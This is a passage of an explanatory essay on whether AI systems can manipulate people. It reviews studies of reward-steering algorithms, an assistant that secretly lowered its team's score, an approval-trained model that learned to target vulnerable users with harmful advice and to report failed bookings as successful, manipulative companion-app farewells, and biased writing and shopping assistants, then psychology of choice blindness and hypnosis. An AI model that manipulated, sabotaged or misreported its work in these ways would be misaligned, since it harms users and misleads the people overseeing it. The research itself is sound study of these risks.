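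The predictor is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on the choices of 484 people who had done the task with nobody trying to steer them. Write *a*ₜ for the person's choice on trial *t*, and *r*ₜ for the reward, which is 1 or 0. After each trial the network updates *x*ₜ, its running summary of everything the person has done and received so far:

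*x*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

From this summary it calculates *p*ₜ₊₁, the probability that the person will choose left next:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*x*ₜ)

Training adjusts *f* and *g* to improve the predictions. For each choice, the penalty is −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability the network assigned to what the person actually did. The penalty is 0.22 when *q* is 0.8 and 2.30 when *q* is 0.1.

The second system learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a score. Training it on real people would require far too many participants, so it trains on the predictor, which simulates a person's choices. On each trial, it receives *x*ₜ and the number of rewards it has already used on each side. It then assigns a reward to the left, the right, both sides or neither, and scores a point if the simulated person chooses left. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it learns a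 policy for collecting as many points as it can within the limit of 25 rewards a side.

When a real person then does the task, the predictor updates *x*ₜ from their choices, and the second system uses *x*ₜ to set the next rewards.

The system can steer the person by choosing when to make each reward available. In an invented example, the person has a 90 per cent chance of going left on 50 trials and a 50 per cent chance on the other 50. The system puts all 25 of the right-hand rewards on the 90 per cent trials, where the person goes right only a tenth of the time and so finds two or three of them. It puts the 25 left-hand rewards on 90 per cent trials too, and the person finds 22 or 23 of those. Over the whole session, the person goes left about 70 times and wins on 32 per cent of those choices, and goes right about 30 times and wins on 8 per cent. Both sides had the same number of rewards,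 but the person sees left rewarded almost four times as often as right.

The system led 157 participants to choose the target side 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. In simulations, it began by rewarding the target several times in a row, then used up the other side's rewards while the person was choosing the target. If the person switched sides, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some people tended to try the other side once and come straight back, so the system placed that side's reward just after they had left, so that they missed it.

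The prediction step mattered. A system that had learned to exploit a simple textbook learning algorithm reached only 58 per cent when Dezfouli and colleagues tested it on simulated humans.

In another of their experiments, people received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could give some of it to the system. The amount they gave was tripled, and the system decided how much to return. A version meant to keep as much as possible learned to repay generously at first, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. Nobody had programmed it to win people's trust and then abuse it. A version meant to equalize earnings used the same method to narrow the gap between the two sides.

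Calling any of this control would be an overstatement. Participants still chose the non-target square three times in ten, even though they had no reason to prefer either one. The system also set the result of every choice a person made, a hundred times in a row. A thief who writes to an engineer has far less power over her, and needs her to copy the files only once.

Later work has used more people and other settings. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that the competition went ahead with 3,521 participants. One entry rewarded the target side at slowly lengthening intervals, so that people would notice a regular pattern, and suspended the pattern whenever they chose the other side. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked with 25 teams of people on a shared task. It acted normally for ten rounds, then tried to lower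 the team's score for the next fifteen, using a model of how the team made decisions. Scores fell below the level predicted from the early rounds. The drop was clear when the assistant used a model learned from data, but could have been chance when it used a hand-built psychological model.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In the cases so far, someone set the hidden goal, but manipulation can also emerge when a developer only wants satisfied customers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, the simulated users approved or disapproved of its replies, and the training made approved replies more likely.

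In some conversations, which resembled therapy, a user might describe being tempted to take drugs again and approve of the reply if it encouraged them. The model was almost entirely well behaved at the start, but within a few rounds of training it was giving that encouragement. In other conversations, users asked it to book a trip, and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Researchers already knew that training on approval can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. These models went further, telling outright lies and giving harmful advice.

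Because not everyone rewards bad advice, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of simulated users who did so to 2 per cent. The model learned to identify these users from the background information it had about each user, and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Encouraging drug use in every conversation would lose the approval of 98 users in 100, and never encouraging it would lose the approval of the other two, so the model had to tell the two groups apart to get everyone's approval. At first the background information described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the result held without those descriptions.

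Standard tests missed the problem. With only 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the trained model then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of their trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

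When the researchers let one of these models write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This looks like self-deception, but a model's written reasoning may not match how it arrived at its answer.

The users in the experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues decided how they would react, so the experiment does not show how many real users would reward such advice or act on it. It shows, however, that if such users exist and something in their messages marks them out, a model trained for approval can learn to identify them without anyone choosing them in advance. For a company with millions of customers, 2 per cent would be tens of thousands of people.

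Something similar may be happening in commercial products. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and most make money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user and send 1,200 farewells to six popular apps. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although no human users were saying goodbye. The apps responded to 37 per cent of the farewells with some form of emotional manipulation. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others mentioned a selfie or a secret that the user would miss by going.

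De Freitas and colleagues tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after a goodbye by as much as 14 times. An increase that large can come from a low starting point, since someone who gets a plain goodbye has little reason to write again. People stayed out of curiosity or anger at the reply rather than enjoyment, and an angry answer counts as engagement even if the person leaves straight afterwards. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to quit the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

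It is hard to tell from outside where these replies come from. A company could have written them into the model's instructions, or training for longer conversations could have produced them. The model might also be imitating clingy characters from the fiction it learned from. De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish, a wellness app that sold no premium extras at the time, as a contrast, expecting it not to manipulate people who were leaving. But even if it never did, researchers couldn't tell from one app whether the business model or some other difference between the apps was the reason.

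### Harm that researchers are not allowed to cause

Nobody in these experiments lost more than a few dollars. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm to participants would be indefensible, so they invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and explained everything to participants afterwards. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary shoppers for the same reason. Williams and colleagues cite both cost and ethical problems as reasons for not studying real users.

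These precautions could make AI look either more or less dangerous than it is. People probably take less care over a dollar than over their savings or their job. Participants in the DeepMind studies also had to stay in the browser window, so they could not look anything up, whereas the engineer could have asked someone. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who may be easier to exploit, and every conversation was short.

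The DeepMind results hint that manipulation has less effect when money is involved. Compared with the cards, the manipulative model got an extra 30 people in 100 to change sides in finance, 18 in policy and 9 in health, but only an extra 10, 3 and 1 in 100 to part with money. These outcomes aren't strictly comparable, because someone can be convinced by an argument and still see no reason to donate. But the gap appears in all three subjects, even though the sums were no larger than three dollars.

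In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has added to its safety rules an exploratory danger threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm. It is also looking for an ethical way to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence, and plans to test voice, video and AI agents.

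## Whether people notice that they are being influenced

In the experiment where GPT-4o steered shoppers towards a bad fitness tracker, a minority said without being asked that they suspected a hidden motive. The others may have noticed nothing, or noticed something and not mentioned it. Researchers can't easily find out which, because they mostly have to rely on what people say about the causes of their own choices. Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about how much people know about these causes.

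### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that introspection gives people hardly any access to how they reach a judgement or a choice. A person can be unaware of what influenced her, of her own reaction to it, or of the connection between the two. For example, if slow music makes a customer stay longer in a shop, she may not notice the music, may not realize how long she has stayed, or may notice both without connecting them.

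In a well-known experiment, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position. When asked directly whether the position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. They could see the row and knew which pair they had picked, but they didn't notice that its position had influenced their choice.

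Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people through the smell of the clothes. They guess that shoppers are used to looking at everything before they decide, which favours whatever they see last.

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain why they chose something, they work out an answer from general ideas about what tends to cause what, rather than observing the reason. In another of their studies, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no difference to how moving people found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same, which suggests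 that those who had read it in the extract were also guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson mention several weaknesses in this evidence. People may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look silly. Something else may have mattered more to any one shopper, so her denial could have been partly right. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics soon objected that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable, and a reanalysis of a related study found that people did have some access to their own reasoning.

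*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking case tests the wrong thing, because introspection reveals the process of deciding and not its causes. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the pairs, hesitated and settled on the last one, without knowing why the last one seemed better. The distinction is a good one, but it does little to ease concerns about manipulation, because a manipulator hides the causes of a decision.

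### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment shows that some of the shoppers must have been wrong about the reasons for their choices, but not which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* by using a card trick.

In one experiment, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the woman they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the opposite face behind each photograph, so the participant picked up a photograph of the woman they had turned down.

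Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The researchers then interviewed everyone and also counted people who claimed only afterwards to have noticed, even if they also pointed to photographs that had not been swapped, which raised the total to at most 26 per cent. When the two faces looked fairly different and people had unlimited time to choose, they still noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps at the time.

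Johansson and colleagues call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that the option they are shown, and then defend, is not the one they chose. Some participants praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that must have come from their original choice, such as a smile when the woman they were shown looked solemn. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones.

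In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, these people had lost track of their own response. The swap came after they had chosen, so it did not influence their choice. The result shows how loosely people monitor their decisions when they have no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have noticed the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

The effect extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked them to sample their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. Hall and colleagues also tested whether people didn't care enough to notice, but motivation made no difference,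 according to the magazine The Psychologist. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) applied the method to investments and pensions.

In later experiments, the group that invented the card trick secretly reversed some of the answers people gave to questionnaires on moral and political issues. Many people accepted the reversed answers as their own and argued for them. This is more troubling than the same mistake about jam, because people are expected to know their own moral and political views. However, the effect is weaker when people have firm convictions or a lot at stake, and questionnaires include many questions on which a person has never formed a firm view. For example, an engineer who had just refused a bribe would be unlikely to accept that she had taken it.

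### Thinking that other people are easier to fool

In interviews, Johansson and colleagues described the card trick, as if it were a different experiment, to people who had shown no sign of noticing it. They then asked whether these people would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed all three swaps, 84 per cent said they would.

Nisbett and Wilson report a similar observation from the psychologist Elliot Aronson, who sometimes told participants after an experiment how he thought it had changed their attitudes. Participants typically found his theory plausible and thought many other people had probably reasoned that way, but didn't think they had done so themselves.

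Psychologists call people's belief that they are less vulnerable to manipulation than they really are the illusion of invulnerability. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin and colleagues found that people resisted misleading advertisements better after seeing that one had fooled them personally. A person who is sure that a chatbot could never mislead her is therefore not much safer, and may check its claims less.

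### An assistant that finishes people's sentences

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested a form of influence that is easy to overlook, the suggestions of an AI writing assistant. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an older model from the makers of ChatGPT. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation in grey text, which they could accept word by word. For some participants, hidden instructions made the model suggest arguments that social media is good, and for others, arguments that it is bad.

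People with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and about a quarter of these people never accepted one. Even so, the group's sentences were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as those of people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people whose assistant favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had no assistant. The critical assistant had an effect of about the same size in the other direction.

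The researchers then asked people about the assistant. The table separates people whose view the assistant had supported from those whose view it had opposed.

| | Assistant supported their view | Assistant opposed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument | 34% | about 20% |

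The top row shows whether people noticed the slant, and the bottom row shows whether they thought it had affected them. People were especially unlikely to notice a slant they agreed with.

Most of the people who did not think the assistant had influenced them may have been right, because the survey shows a net difference of only ten people in 100. The question about balance is also a crude measure, because someone can find a one-sided suggestion reasonable.

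Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues repeated the test in two further experiments with 2,582 people in all, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024) and published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The topics were more contentious, including the death penalty and whether people with criminal convictions should be allowed to vote. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale, about as far as the political chatbots moved people in a quarter of an hour of open argument.

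Most participants were unaware of the bias in the suggestions. Scientific American reports that they also tended not to notice that their own thinking had changed. Attitudes still shifted when the researchers warned people about the bias.

One explanation for the effect is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-written arguments did, which would fit this explanation. But Particle.news reports that attitudes moved even when people did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps it is enough that the suggestions interrupt people mid-thought and make them repeatedly consider one side of the question.

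### A shop assistant with a favourite product

An online shop, unlike the model in these experiments, has an interest in the outcome. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant, which was instructed not to lie, asked about their preferences and subtly promoted one product. The promoted product differed between groups.

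Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36 per cent of people would have chosen the other product if the assistant had promoted that one instead. People also found the promoted product 19 per cent more attractive. The purchase was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following the advice.

Despite the paper's title, 61 per cent of the participants noticed that the assistant was trying to steer them. They were still more likely to choose the promoted product, though the effect was stronger among those who did not notice. One harmless explanation is that a customer may recognize a sales pitch and still think the product sounds better, as people do with human sales staff.

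People were much worse at noticing influence in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,012 participants and five newer models. Only 22.3 per cent of those who talked to a model promoting sponsored products said they perceived any bias. On a measure that combined several signs of detection, 17.9 per cent were accurate.

Several things could explain the gap between 61 and 22 per cent. An assistant that keeps returning to one of only two products is fairly easy to notice, and the 2024 assistant was basic. The researchers may also have asked in different ways. Asking people whether the assistant tried to influence them might suggest the idea, and some may say yes because they assume that shops always try to influence customers.

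Both shopping studies measured whether people noticed the attempt to influence them, which is different from knowing whether it worked. It also falls outside Nisbett and Wilson's scheme, because shoppers can read every word of the assistant's messages and still be unaware of the purpose behind them. People in the shopping and writing experiments also knew that they were dealing with software and what they were choosing or writing. The pump engineer was mistaken about who her colleague was and about what she was doing when she copied the files, so the share of shoppers who see through a sales pitch is a poor guide to how many engineers would see through a false drill.

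### How far the evidence goes

Ben Newell and David Shanks argue in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), a critical review, that many claims of unconscious influence rest on poor tests of awareness. A person who was aware of an influence can appear unaware of it if the question used to test her awareness is vague, comes too late or asks about the wrong thing.

The stocking experiment is open to this objection. If people preferred whichever pair they examined last, as Nisbett and Wilson themselves suspect, a shopper might truthfully deny that being on the right had made any difference. She might also have agreed that she favoured the last pair she handled, but nobody asked her about that.

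Johansson and colleagues expected this kind of criticism. They accept that people would probably have detected more swaps in a more searching test, such as one that made them say after every choice whether something was wrong. But they wanted to know what people notice in an ordinary situation, where nobody asks. This seems the right thing to measure in the engineer's case, since a thief can rely on her being in an ordinary, trusting frame of mind. It also means she may be close to noticing. In the card experiment, detecting one swap was enough to make people suspicious of the photographs that followed, and a casual question from a colleague might do the same for her.

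Even proof that people were unaware of an influence would not show that it controlled them. Everyone's choices have causes they are unaware of, such as the order in which they saw the options or how well they slept. The shopper who picks the stockings on the right is not under anybody's control. A shopkeeper who knew about the effect could sell more of the most profitable pair by putting it there, but could not make any particular customer buy it. Werner and colleagues estimate that almost two thirds of their participants would have picked the same product whichever one the assistant promoted. People find it harder to resist an influence they are unaware of, but their unawareness is little evidence of how strong it is.

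### The argument from self-knowledge

There is a more general reason for doubting that people can tell when something has influenced them, and it does not depend on the details of any experiment. It goes roughly like this:

1. When people make up their minds, they are aware of some reasons and of coming to a decision, but not of everything that made those reasons seem convincing.
2. A hidden influence succeeds by changing which reasons a person thinks of, or how convincing they seem, without the person noticing anything unusual.
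3. A decision that results from such an influence can therefore feel the same as any other decision.
4. Introspection can only tell people about what goes on in their own minds.
5. So introspection cannot rule out that a hidden influence produced the decision.

The first premise is only that people don't notice some of the causes of their behavior. This is a safer claim than Nisbett and Wilson's thesis, because they doubt that people can observe their higher mental processes at all. The philosophical reply to the stocking case is compatible with the premise.

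The second premise is true largely by definition, because influence that a person notices is no longer hidden. The argument therefore can't show that hidden influence is common, or that looking for it is useless. Inspecting a banknote can't rule out a perfect forgery, but it is still worthwhile because most forgeries are bad. Likewise, many attempts to influence people leave traces. People feel hurried or flattered, or they wonder why the assistant keeps mentioning the same vacuum cleaner.

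The fourth premise may matter most for the engineer. Her introspection was accurate. If someone had asked why she copied the files, she would have said that a colleague wanted help with a security drill, and that was why she did it. She was wrong about who owned a folder and whether the security team had planned an exercise, and she could not have learned either fact through introspection.

A person who has noticed no influence has some evidence that there was none, but this evidence is weak if people seldom notice influence when it occurs. Imagine 200 shoppers, half of whom talk to an assistant that steers them and half to an honest one. Suppose that 22 of the 100 who are steered notice it, roughly as in the 2026 experiments, and that nobody suspects the honest assistant. Then 178 people notice nothing, and 78 of them have been steered. A shopper who has noticed nothing should put the chance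 that she was steered at 44 per cent, only slightly below the 50 per cent she started with. At the detection rate of 61 per cent that Werner and colleagues found, the chance would be 28 per cent.

### Records, earlier commitments and other people

The missing information mostly lies outside the person's mind, for example in a written record, which can show a change of opinion that the writer has forgotten. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who surveyed high school students on 30 issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups with a fellow student who was secretly working for the researchers and had well-prepared arguments against the group's view. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it.

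Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and told them the answers would be checked. On average, the former supporters remembered having been against busing, and none of the students said the discussion had changed their mind. Without the first questionnaire, no one could have shown that their views had changed. Jakesch and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They waited until the end of the study to ask people what they had thought of social media beforehand, and the assistant seems to have slightly altered those recollections too.

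A record of someone's earlier view can show that it has changed, but not why. The students may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument against busing. A saved conversation is more informative because someone can check the claims in it, although it won't contain facts that the influencer chose to leave out. The influencer must also be unable to alter the record. In the questionnaire version of the choice-blindness experiments, people had their written answers in front of them, but the researchers had changed those answers.

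An earlier commitment can stop a harmful act even if nobody detects the influence behind it. If the engineer had already decided never to move confidential files without first phoning the security office, she would not have needed to judge whether this request was honest. But a cover story can make the rule seem not to apply, for example by presenting the request as a test that a phone call would spoil. A commitment also stops people from acting on good reasons as well as bad ones, so they can sensibly make only a few. An influencer can also exploit commitments. If people do come to believe what they have written, getting someone to write a few sentences in favour of a cause is a way of influencing them.

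Outsiders are not much better than the person concerned at guessing what influences that person's behaviour. The psychologists Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, and that those who held back denied that the bystanders had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson report that outsiders who were told about the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. An outsider who reads the engineer's messages may find them as reasonable as she did. If everyone in the office uses the same biased assistant, they may all lean the same way, so no one would stand out.

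Other people can contribute different information. Researchers discovered most of the influences in this section by comparing people who had been exposed to them with people who had not, which nobody can do alone. Colleagues can make a rough version of this comparison by sharing what an assistant told each of them. The engineer would not have needed even that, because the head of security knew there was no drill. The request to tell nobody until the exercise was over kept her from asking him.

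## Whether the will can be overridden

The engineer copied the files because she believed the drill was real. Literal mind control would not need a story, because it would make her do something she knew was wrong or dangerous, however much she wanted to refuse. People have at times hoped or feared that hypnosis, hidden messages and brainwashing could do this. Brain implants are a different question because they would act directly on the nervous system, not through anything a person reads, hears or sees.

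### A snake and a beaker of acid

The argument about hypnosis goes back to two French schools of the 1880s. *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* (Orne, 1962) reports that the school at Nancy regarded a hypnotized person as an automaton who would carry out any suggestion. Doctors at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris observed that even deeply hypnotized people refused suggestions they disliked. *Hypnosis in Interrogation* (Deshere), an article the CIA released in 1993, describes a famous demonstration by Pierre Janet of the Paris school. In front of judges and magistrates, a hypnotized woman obediently stabbed people with rubber daggers and "poisoned" others with sugar. After the visitors had left, Janet's assistants told her that she was alone and would now undress, and she woke at once.

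Two later experiments seemed to support the Nancy school. In 1939, Rowland told two deeply hypnotized people that a live rattlesnake was a coil of rope and asked them to pick it up. One reached for it and hit a pane of invisible glass, while the other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more people reached for the snake even though Rowland had not disguised it as rope, and two threw concentrated sulphuric acid at an assistant's face when Rowland told them to. He asked 42 people who were not hypnotized to pick up the snake, and all but one were too frightened to go near the snake's box. In 1952, Young got similar results with seven of eight hypnotized people, who recoiled from the same acts when awake.

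Both researchers had put strong pressure on the hypnotized people and much less on the others. Orne and Evans therefore repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with better comparison groups (*Social control in the psychological experiment*, 1965). They chose six students who responded strongly to hypnosis and six who had shown no response in at least two sessions. Evans told the second six to fool an expert hypnotist by pretending to be deeply hypnotized, but did not tell them what the hypnotist would ask them to do. Orne, the hypnotist, then tested all twelve without knowing who was pretending.

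In the real-simulator design, the hypnotist can't tell the hypnotized people from the pretenders, so he gives both groups the same orders, pressure and unintended hints. If only the hypnotized people obey, hypnosis may be the reason. If the pretenders obey too, hypnosis is not needed to explain why either group obeyed.

The session began with harmless objects and reptiles, followed by a highly venomous red-bellied black snake, again behind hidden glass. Next, the students watched fuming nitric acid dissolve a halfpenny for about a minute, and Orne asked them to take the coin out with a bare hand and immediately put the hand in soapy water. Finally, he secretly replaced the acid with a harmless coloured liquid and ordered them to throw the "acid" at Evans.

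Five of the six hypnotized students did everything the experimenter asked. The sixth became upset on seeing a harmless lizard and stopped. All six people pretending to be hypnotized attempted every task. Orne and Evans also tested people who were awake and not pretending, and varied whether the experimenter acted as if he expected them to obey.

| Group | What the experimenter seemed to expect | Threw the "acid" |
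|---|---|---|
| Hypnotized | Obedience | 5 of 6 |
| Pretending to be hypnotized | Obedience | 6 of 6 |
| Awake | Obedience | 5 of 6 |
| Awake | Refusal | 1 of 6 |
| Hypnotized the day before, now awake | Not necessarily obedience | 2 of 5 |

Some of the people pretending to be hypnotized threw the beaker as well as the liquid. The groups were tiny, but the results matched the experimenter's expectations much more closely than they matched who was hypnotized.

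### Why people reached for the snake

Nearly everyone who obeyed said afterwards that they had felt quite safe, even if the tasks disgusted them. They were sure responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. Some thought the snake had no fangs or venom left, or that the assistant would duck. Others doubted the acid was real even as they put a hand in it, and one student thought Evans was an illusion made with mirrors. Orne and Evans also informally showed the tasks to colleagues, and none would even take the coin out of the acid.

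The students were responding to what Orne called demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which participants infer what is expected of them and that it is safe to comply. These include the experimenter's tone, the laboratory, campus rumours and the procedure itself. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962), he describes asking some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

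Orne was looking for a task that people would refuse when awake, to test whether hypnosis would make them do it. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each sheet requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and said he would come back eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They still continued for hours, and later explained that they had thought it was a test of endurance. Orne admits that these trials were informal, with only three or four people in each group.

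Orne's interviews suggested that people often respond to the cues without being aware of it, rather than consciously play-acting. He also warned that the pretenders can only show that cues might explain what hypnotized people do. Someone pretending to be drunk may stagger convincingly, but that doesn't mean drunk people are pretending.

Orne and Evans say that their experiment can't settle whether hypnosis could make someone commit a crime. They showed that Rowland and Young had not demonstrated it, since people would do the same tasks in a laboratory without hypnosis. Hypnosis may still have made the tasks easier. When the hypnotized students remembered the session, they said they had felt more passive and less worried about the consequences than they did awake.

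### The case for hypnotic control

Some researchers thought they had better evidence. Wells got a hypnotized person to steal a dollar bill from his coat after the session, and the person didn't remember the theft and vehemently denied it. Watkins, an army officer, told a hypnotized soldier that a superior officer was a Japanese soldier, and the man attacked his superior. Watkins also got a member of the Women's Army Corps to reveal classified information that she had said she would keep to herself.

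Orne objects that these acts were not really dangerous to the people who committed them. A person who takes a dollar at a professor's request can assume that the professor will sort it out. The woman's superior was present when she gave away the secret, and the soldier may have welcomed an excuse to hit an officer.

An experiment by Kline is harder to dismiss. A lawyer who had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law exposed himself in what looked like a public place. The police had helped keep the public away, presumably without his knowledge. Some hypnotists failed to get him to do it, and the only one who succeeded by simply telling him to already had a relationship with him. Orne found this striking, but it was a single case, and nobody tested whether the same person could have talked the lawyer into it without hypnosis.

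The criminal cases raise the same difficulty. In Denmark, a man robbed two banks for his hypnotist and killed two people during the second robbery. He and the hypnotist had been cellmates in prison and had shared a delusional plan to save the country from communism. The court found the robber insane and convicted the hypnotist as an accomplice, without deciding whether hypnosis had caused the crime. In Germany, a lonely young schoolteacher gave money to a neighbour for years, and shot himself in the arm after the neighbour hypnotised him and suggested that he would. Orne calls this the most convincing case, because it is hard to see another motive for the shooting. But most of the evidence came from what the teacher later said under hypnosis, when people can invent memories or lie.

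In all three cases that Orne considered well documented, the hypnotist and the victim had a long and intense relationship before the crime. He found no case in which a stranger had hypnotized someone and turned them into a tool.

The dispute had gone on for almost a century when Orne (1972) offered an explanation in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* Each side could explain away any result, so no experiment could prove either wrong. Wells held that anyone who refused an order was not hypnotized deeply enough, while Milton Erickson, on the other side, could say that anyone who obeyed must have wanted to do it already.

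Orne concluded there was no evidence that hypnosis gives the hypnotist more control over a person than he already had. He allowed that it might make some acts easier, as a couple of drinks or the encouragement of friends can, partly because it gives people an excuse. He thought peer pressure was probably the stronger influence. Stanley Milgram's experiments had already shown how far people would obey without hypnosis.

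His own conclusion has nearly the same fault he found in the others. He says hypnosis can't compel people to do what they would not "ordinarily" do, but he counts anything they might do under social pressure as ordinary. Almost any crime could fit a definition that broad. The claim can still be tested, since it would be wrong if hypnotized people reliably did something that equally pressured people refused to do, but ethics committees are unlikely to allow the most interesting version of that experiment.

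Later research on milder suggestions supports him. Researchers measure suggestibility by giving people a series of suggestions, for instance that they will forget something or see something that isn't there, and counting how many take effect. *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion* (Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2020) reports that hypnotic induction typically raises that count by only one and a half to two out of twelve, and in two studies it didn't raise it at all. The experiences can be real. In one brain-scanning study, highly suggestible people saw colour in a grey pattern, with or without an induction, and their brain activity suggested that they were not just imagining it.

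A suggested movement can also feel involuntary even when the person could have stopped it. That feeling may be why 49 per cent of people in a survey that Lynn and colleagues cite were wary of giving up their free will to a hypnotist. In a more recent paper that SciTechDaily describes, Lynn and two colleagues call the belief that hypnotized people can't resist suggestions a common myth.

Since hypnosis works through words, an AI system with a convincing voice could presumably deliver the suggestions, and a text chatbot might deliver some of them. The person would still have to go along with it. Deshere tried to hypnotize four people by talking to them in their sleep. Three woke up and angrily asked what was going on, and the fourth stayed asleep. Deshere still thinks a therapist can hypnotize a trusting patient without mentioning hypnosis, but Orne flatly denies that anyone can be hypnotized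 unawares. If Deshere is right, someone who confides in a chatbot as they would in a therapist might enter hypnosis without having agreed to it. They would be relaxed and perhaps a little more suggestible, but nothing in the experiments indicates that they would hand over their employer's designs.

### Subliminal messages

A subliminal message is a word, picture or sound that is too brief or too faint for a person to notice. The idea became famous in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola at a New Jersey cinema by flashing messages during the films. He admitted five years later that he had too little data for the result to mean anything.

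People register some things they don't consciously see. If a word flashes for a few hundredths of a second, they are slightly quicker to classify a related word that follows, and many laboratories have repeated this finding. But the effect is tiny and tends to disappear if the second word comes more than about a tenth of a second after the first.

Changing what people do is harder, and the successful attempts mostly worked on something they already wanted. In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of a brand of iced tea at students. Those who were thirsty became more likely to choose it, while the others were hardly affected. In an earlier Canadian experiment with words about thirst, thirsty people drank more and the rest did not. A hidden message may therefore influence which drink a thirsty person picks, at least for a few minutes. These experiments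 used single words or brand names, which are much simpler than an instruction to copy certain files into a certain folder.

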